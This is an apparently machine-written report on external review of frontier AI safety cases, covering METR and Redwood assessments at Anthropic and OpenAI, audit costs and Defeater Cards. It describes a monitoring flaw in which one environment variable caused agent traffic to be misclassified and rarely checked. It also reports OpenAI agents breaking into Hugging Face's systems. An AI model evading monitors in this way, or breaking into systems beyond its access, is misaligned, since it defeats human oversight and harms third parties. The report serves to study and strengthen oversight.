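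In the same period, METR ran a wider exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR itself assessed the risks from AI agents inside the four companies, so it did not have to start from a developer's framing.

A longer investigation at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. In May METR had objected that Anthropic considered only the full automation of research, not large speed-ups short of it. The November estimate, which covers newer models, makes that objection look well founded.

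The case that the outsiders corrected a biased estimate is weaker. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 times for one of its models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR's corresponding figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said its figure differed because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

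Infobae also reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, and that METR treated this as very weak evidence. The polls METR distrusted in November made a model look extremely powerful, but it had also distrusted a staff survey in May that made the model look harmless. This suggests METR was sceptical of surveys in general, not just of evidence that favoured the company.

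Readers cannot easily check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would have helped other developers go faster.

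The report may yet affect Anthropic's decisions. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands relative to that policy.

Anthropic does not seek outside review of everything it publishes about risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, had the authority to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

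### The pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI. CNA reports that each sent one researcher, who worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The researchers assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood when they arrived. OpenAI was expanding that monitoring at the time, so its own staff might have found some of these problems soon afterwards.

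OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood had been free to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations, but not in this one. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pilot is good evidence that two outsiders can find unknown weaknesses in three weeks, but it gives the public much weaker evidence that the safeguards now work.

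Around the same time, METR and Redwood investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They worked on site for six days. According to GovAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

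### The November 2026 agreements

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi describes using their announcements:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and that reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.
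- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to safety case documentation.
- **Goodfire** will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make them safer. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

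If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend 24 person-months on their four claims, six times what the reviewers of DeepMind's case spent. But OpenAI agreed on the scope of each assessment in advance, so a serious problem could fall outside all four assessments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

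Critics object most strongly to the limits on access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. At Anthropic in 2025, METR could contact employees privately and compare what they told it with the company's official answers. Apollo's terms would make that check much harder.

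Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, thinks the company is quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such arrangements work, but he is also in dispute with the company.

OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, Boise State Public Radio reports. The company also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask it for statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access covers the tools and models most important for checking the safety claims.

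The publication terms are better than those of the summer pilot in one respect. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

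If Apollo started when OpenAI signed the agreements, its four months will end in March 2027. OpenAI and Transluce also plan a second assessment for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. That could help show whether an outsider's findings change what a developer does, which is hard to judge from the reviews so far.

In the table, "new" means that the developer had not already published the point. Somebody inside the company may still have known about it.

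| What the outsiders examined | Access | Effort | New defeaters | Effect on the developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's scheming case (April 2026) | Published documents and brief contact | Six people, about 4 person-months | A counter-example on stealth; weak support for the broad claims | Appeared almost a year after the case, which may not have informed deployment |
| Anthropic's first sabotage report (October 2025) | Unredacted report, written answers, one employee interview | Small team, ten weeks | Possible training pressure on the model's written reasoning | Anthropic revised the report; the models were already in use |
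| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March 2026) | Unredacted report and answers to over two dozen questions | Small team, three weeks | Doubts about test recognition and about limits on the model's abilities | Anthropic revised the report; the model was already in use |
| Anthropic's argument about automated research (May 2026) | Survey questions and summaries of the follow-up | Small team, about seven weeks | An inaccurate survey result; answer options too coarse | METR expected a correction; the model was already in use |
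| Anthropic's monitoring of agents (March 2026) | Part of the live monitoring system | One person, three weeks | Several vulnerabilities | The pilot tested a safeguard, not a release decision |
| Anthropic's pace of research (August to October 2026) | Internal data and staff interviews | 11 weeks | Progress about twice as fast as before | Anthropic promised its own analysis |
| OpenAI's internal systems (July to August 2026) | Code, documentation and some staff | Two people, three weeks | Several vulnerabilities | OpenAI reported fixes, which the researchers had not verified |
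| Four assessments at OpenAI (agreed November 2026) | Agreed models, data and staff | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo | Assessments due to run into 2027 | Too early to judge |

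## What separation costs and how it can be arranged

METR finished several of its reviews after the models had been in public use for weeks. Delay is the most visible drawback of a second team, which also needs time to learn the system, lacks some of the first team's knowledge, takes up scarce experts' time and gains access to company secrets. An internal challenger with a free week adds little burden, while an outside team that starts from nothing can take months.

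### Time and money

The three-month review of Google DeepMind's scheming case produced one round of criticism, and the reviewers did not assess a revised case. The six reviewers could have done the same four person-months of work in about three weeks if they had worked full time. That may still be too slow for a developer whose next release is weeks away, and adding reviewers does not shorten the wait for the developer's answers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* leaves open whether a faster cycle is possible and how many rounds a case would need.

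A safety case can also expire before a slow review is finished. DeepMind limited its argument to the model's "immediate successors" within four months, so a three-month review would use up most of that period.

Reviewers can do much of their work before the model is finished. In the invented cyber case, a reviewer could question the 50% threshold and try the tasks during training, and only the 12% score has to wait for the finished model. GovAI notes that outsiders can test a model during training without delaying its release.

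In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest checking each part of a company's safety work about as often as it changes. Auditors might examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and leave fast-changing settings to automatic monitoring. When a new model arrives, auditors would then need to re-examine only the parts of the safety case it affects, provided someone identifies those parts correctly.

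Brundage and colleagues also estimate prices, which they call very uncertain:

- A limited audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and last from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors would test one system, mostly from outside, and take most of the company's statements on trust.
- A moderate audit might cost $1 million or more and last several months. The auditors would read unredacted safety cases, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff.
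- Continuous oversight could cost several million dollars a year.

These audits cover a company's safety and security practices broadly, so a review of one safety case might cost less. The developer's staff also have to vet and escort the visitors, supply laptops and negotiate contracts. GovAI points out that much of this resembles hiring a new employee, and that standard contracts and a dedicated liaison would reduce the work.

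### Learning the system

Some of the external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had never worked on one before. They started by reading about the method, and the structured part of their work took up only six weeks of the three-month review. For a new team, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends a workshop with an expert and a practice review of a small case that another team has already examined. Experienced reviewers could skip most of this preparation.

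A second review by the same people should therefore take less work, but they may grow friendlier with the developer. GovAI discusses rotating evaluators between reviews, which limits this familiarity but requires teaching each newcomer the developer's systems. If there are too few evaluators to rotate, colleagues who don't work at the developer can check the findings from time to time.

Builders don't write down everything they know. METR's researcher at Anthropic found that changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on, made the company's software misclassify an AI agent's traffic, so the monitoring system was much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Outsiders can gain this kind of knowledge, but the researcher found the flaw only by working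 with the real system, and a reviewer who had only a written safety case would have had little chance of finding it.

Suppose the simulated network in the cyber suite resets every hour, and the builder is so used to this that she no longer thinks about it. A separate author who doesn't know about the resets won't realize that any attack needing more than an hour will fail, however capable the model is. Interviewing the builder helps only if the author thinks to ask about resets. The author might learn more by watching the builder run the suite and seeing the network restart. GovAI recommends demonstrations of this kind, along with access to meetings, although it warns that employees may censor themselves when an evaluator is present.

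### Scarce experts and company secrets

Many people who understand frontier models well enough to review them also own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors. Under their proposal, the lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company under review, but other team members could take part if they disclosed their holdings. Recent former employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's lead. A company could get around these rules by appointing a lead auditor in name only, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues suggest making the lead sign the findings.

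An auditing firm can also depend too heavily on one client. Other industries typically treat it as a threat to independence when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% from each, so it would need other clients, or the limit would have to be higher for AI.

Outside review also takes experts away from other safety work. According to GovAI, organisations that send staff into a developer may have fewer people left for research or for testing models before release. Stricter independence rules would shrink the pool of experts further. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and a similar rule for AI evaluators could put off good candidates.

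Outside reviewers pose a greater confidentiality risk than in-house authors because they may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the review. Developers can reduce this risk with escorts, company laptops and limits on what visitors can take away, but each measure slows the review, and a developer that controls an evaluator's notes can weaken the evaluator's independence.

Developers have legal worries too. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company may fear that it would also have to hand over a frank list of flaws in its own safety case, and so prefer to discuss the flaws only in meetings.

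*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a company that withholds evidence for good reason still say that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. When a company has no good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion from its refusal to share the evidence, as financial auditors do.

### When a review is worth the delay

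The value of a review depends on how often it changes a decision. Suppose 30% of a company's safety cases contain a defeater that the builders missed and that would stop the release if found. If reviewers catch 40% of these defeaters, they change the decision in 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of cases.

Suppose the review costs $1 million and delays the release by four weeks, and each week of delay costs $10 million. The total cost is $41 million, nearly all of it from the delay. The review pays for itself if the releases it stops would have caused an average loss of more than $41 million / 0.12, or about $342 million.

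Many of those releases would have done no harm, because a decisive defeater may show only that the evidence is too weak. If one in ten would have caused $5 billion in damage, the average loss is $500 million and the review is worthwhile. But the company bears the whole cost of the delay, while other people may bear most of the damage. If the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own average loss is $100 million, and it will decide the review isn't worth the money.

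Starting the review earlier can change that decision. If most of it happens during training and the release slips by only one week, the cost falls to $11 million and the break-even loss to about $92 million. The review is then worthwhile even for a company that counts only its own losses.

The catch rate matters as much as the delay. Every row in this table assumes the same $41 million cost. The catch rates are invented, but the direction in which they differ is plausible. Experienced reviewers of DeepMind's case spotted problems more readily than their colleagues, and METR needed Anthropic's internal records for some of its most useful corrections.

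| Reviewers | Catch rate | Decisions changed | Break-even loss | Chance of a decisive defeater after a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists with only the written case | 10% | 3% | $1.37 billion | 28% |
| Specialists with only the written case | 25% | 7.5% | $547 million | 24% |
| Specialists with some internal records | 40% | 12% | $342 million | 20% |
| Specialists with records, staff and live systems | 60% | 18% | $228 million | 15% |

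The last column shows why decision-makers should be cautious when a review finds nothing. The chance of a decisive defeater was 30% before any review. If reviewers who catch 40% of such defeaters find none, the chance is still about 20%, because they would often have missed one.

False alarms add less to the cost. If the reviewers wrongly delay 5% of sound cases by another four weeks, the average cost per review rises by $1.4 million.

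A company that already uses internal challengers should count only what outsiders add. If the challengers catch 30% of the decisive defeaters, 21% of cases still contain one. The remaining defeaters are harder to find, so the outsiders' catch rate might drop from 40% to 25%. Outsiders would then change about 5% of decisions, and the break-even loss would rise to roughly $780 million.

All of these figures assume that the builders search as hard as they did before, but they may search less if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. With a 40% catch rate, review reduces the share of models released with an undetected decisive defeater from 30% to 18%. If the builders relax and the share of flawed cases rises from 30% to 50%, the share released with an undetected defeater returns to 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%, and the company has paid $41 million for no improvement. Reviewers can relax too,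 as QinetiQ did when it endorsed the Nimrod work without reading the reports.

To prevent this, somebody has to remain responsible for the whole argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* assigns that responsibility to the organisation, in a culture where staff can raise flaws without being blamed for them. In practice, though, a particular manager has to notice when the builders have stopped searching for flaws, because an organisation as a whole can't.

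### Comparing the arrangements

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements, based on the evidence about bias and the costs above.

| Arrangement | Bias removed | Knowledge kept | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders write alone | Only what their own discipline removes | All of it | Least |
| Builders write and internal challengers attack | Some attachment to the method; little of the company's incentive to release | Nearly all | Little, if the challengers know the field |
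| A separate internal team writes, with builders as witnesses | Much of the attachment to the method; little of the company's incentive | Whatever the authors think to ask about | Long for the first case, shorter afterwards |
| Outsiders review a finished case | Attachment and much of the incentive, depending on who pays | Mostly what the builders wrote down | Weeks or months, often just before or after release |
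| Embedded assessors work from early on | The same at first, though familiarity may grow | Much of it, through staff and live systems | Little extra delay, but a continuous demand on staff |

Adding internal challengers takes fewer resources than any other way to improve on builders working alone. The builders keep their knowledge and their responsibility, and the challengers need only enough time to read the case and test its weak points. But the challengers can't do much about the wish they share with the builders to release the model.

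A separate internal team has that weakness too, and it must learn the system before it can write anything. Its work will also do little to persuade outsiders, since Brundage and colleagues consider even an internal audit department too dependent to give credible assurance on its own. The arrangement makes most sense when no single builder knows enough to write a good case, for example because the argument combines tests, training methods and monitoring from five different teams. Any author would then have to learn most of the system from scratch, so separation adds less work.

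Of the two outside arrangements, early access is usually better than a late review because an embedded assessor can question a threshold before the company has built a release plan around it. GovAI recommends continuous assessment that covers at least how developers monitor their internal AI agents, how they restrict those agents, and whether their models remain aligned, with evaluators publishing a detailed report at least every quarter. Until there are enough evaluators, GovAI would accept periodic reviews with a flexible end date, plus extra reviews after serious incidents or major changes. The flexible end date matters because reviews can take longer than planned. METR and Redwood planned two days on site for the Hugging Face investigation and needed six.

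Other industries use resident inspectors. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at every plant, and American bank supervisors keep staff permanently at the largest banks. A nuclear plant changes slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful for years. But an embedded AI assessor would have to keep relearning a developer's systems, which makes continuous access more valuable and more expensive.

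Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited audit as a minimum for all frontier developers, and the moderate audit as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. Some contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if developers followed this advice. These contributors also know better than most people what such audits involve. Neither this paper nor GovAI's recommends having a separate team inside the developer write the safety case.

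### A staged challenge

A company can combine several of these arrangements. Barrett and colleagues start with the authoring team, which for a cyber case should include at least cybersecurity experts, safety engineers and frontier AI experts. This mix achieves little if the person who builds the tests makes all the decisions and the others only edit her wording. In that case, the document's history will show that she made nearly every important change.

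The team then attacks its own argument in regular sessions. It can use pre-mortems, language models that search for defeaters, and a checklist of common faults. The checklist in Barrett and colleagues includes whether the team has left enough time to fill the gaps it finds, and whether key terms keep the same meaning throughout. For example, "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than in the claims below it. These sessions fail when people raise only the doubts they can already answer. A manager should be suspicious if the team closes every doubt within a day and never changes a test, a threshold or a claim.

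The next arrangement uses internal challengers, who are experts from elsewhere in the company. Before they see the builders' risk assessment, they should write down how they think the model could cause harm and what evidence would reassure them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives similar advice to external reviewers. Reviewers who follow it repeat some of the developer's analysis, which takes time but also helps them understand the system. A friendly briefing from the builders can make the challengers' list less independent. If their first list has the same items as the builders', in the same order and nearly the same words, they probably did not write it independently.

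Challengers can also fail because the company picked whoever was free or picked people who report to the manager in charge of the release. They may then object to wording and formatting but never to the conclusion, or withdraw serious objections without new evidence.

The builders should answer each objection in writing, whether they refute it, fix the problem or accept it as residual doubt. A reply can appear to concede an objection but leave the safety case's conclusion unchanged. In the cyber case, the builder might change "the model lacks the capability" to "the model did not show the capability with our tools", but still conclude that the release poses no unacceptable risk. Comparing the two drafts would show that the supporting claim had become weaker while the claims that depend on it had stayed the same.

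One named person should settle the disputes that remain. GovAI wants a senior employee responsible for safety to be accountable for reviewing embedded assessors' findings and overseeing the company's response. Under its proposal, serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The same employee could rule on disputes with internal challengers, as long as they do not also run the project. That person may still give in to deadline pressure. The usual sign would be several doubts moving from "open" to "accepted" in the last few days before a release, each with a one-line explanation.

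Outside reviewers come last in this sequence. Barrett and colleagues suggest government agencies, independent researchers or organisations that test models. GovAI would require the developer to explain each time it refuses embedded assessors access. Two warning signs are easy to check from outside the company: the reviewers list important evidence they requested but didn't receive, or their report is dated after the release. Giving outside reviewers the test plan during the earlier stages would make a late report less likely.

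The authors revise the case after every stage. They should also list in advance the changes that would require another review, such as a model update or access to new tools. Without that list, the company may keep using a case written for an earlier version of the system. Anyone can spot this by comparing the model version named in the case with the one in use.

### Recording who found what

Most of these warning signs are visible only if somebody keeps a good log. Gohar and colleagues designed Defeater Cards for this purpose. Each card records the defeater's origin, the claim it challenges, the assumptions behind it, its severity and the remaining risk. It also has a date, a version number and a status, such as open or mitigated, and it keeps the full exchange of objections and replies, including the rejected ones.

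In one of their examples, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. When the sensors disagree, the drone may switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The safety argument relied on the extra sensors as a safeguard, but according to the card, combining badly calibrated sensors can make errors worse. The proposed fix is also not available on every aircraft, so the defeater stays open.

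To measure whether separation is worthwhile, a company would have to add each finder's role to the cards. The cards record contributors' professional backgrounds but omit their names to protect privacy, and a background such as "network security" does not show whether the person built the test suite. Omitting names also lets a reviewer judge how serious each defeater is without knowing who raised it, as long as the role is hidden from the reviewer too.

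If the builders and a separate team then search the same draft for the same number of hours, the company can count the defeaters that each team found and the other missed, and divide each count by the cost of that team's time. The separate team's result measures what separation adds for the money, and the builders' result indicates what the company might lose by taking them off the case.

A clear answer would require many cases. If separate reviewers changed the decision in three of 20 cases, the observed rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%. By the earlier calculation, the review would be justified only if the average loss were above $1.37 billion at a rate of 3%, or about $108 million at 38%. Several developers could get a more precise figure by pooling their logs, if they agreed on what counts as a serious defeater.

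The company also can't tell from the log how many decisive defeaters everybody missed. Incidents after release reveal some of them, so the company should check after each one whether the cause was already on a card. If it was, the searchers had found the problem, and the failure was in the decision. If not, the company needs different searchers or better access for them.

A team can also manipulate the log by leaving out serious defeaters or picking minor ones to make the case look robust, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". Rewarding reviewers for the number of cards they file would encourage a similar problem, because they could split one objection into five. In either case, the number of cards would grow without any change to the tests, thresholds or claims.

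Filling in the cards also takes time. Gohar and colleagues have demonstrated them on two systems and published 12 more examples, but they have not yet studied how other people use them. A team under pressure might leave many fields blank. A company could start by requiring full cards only for defeaters that might change a release decision, and a single line for the rest.
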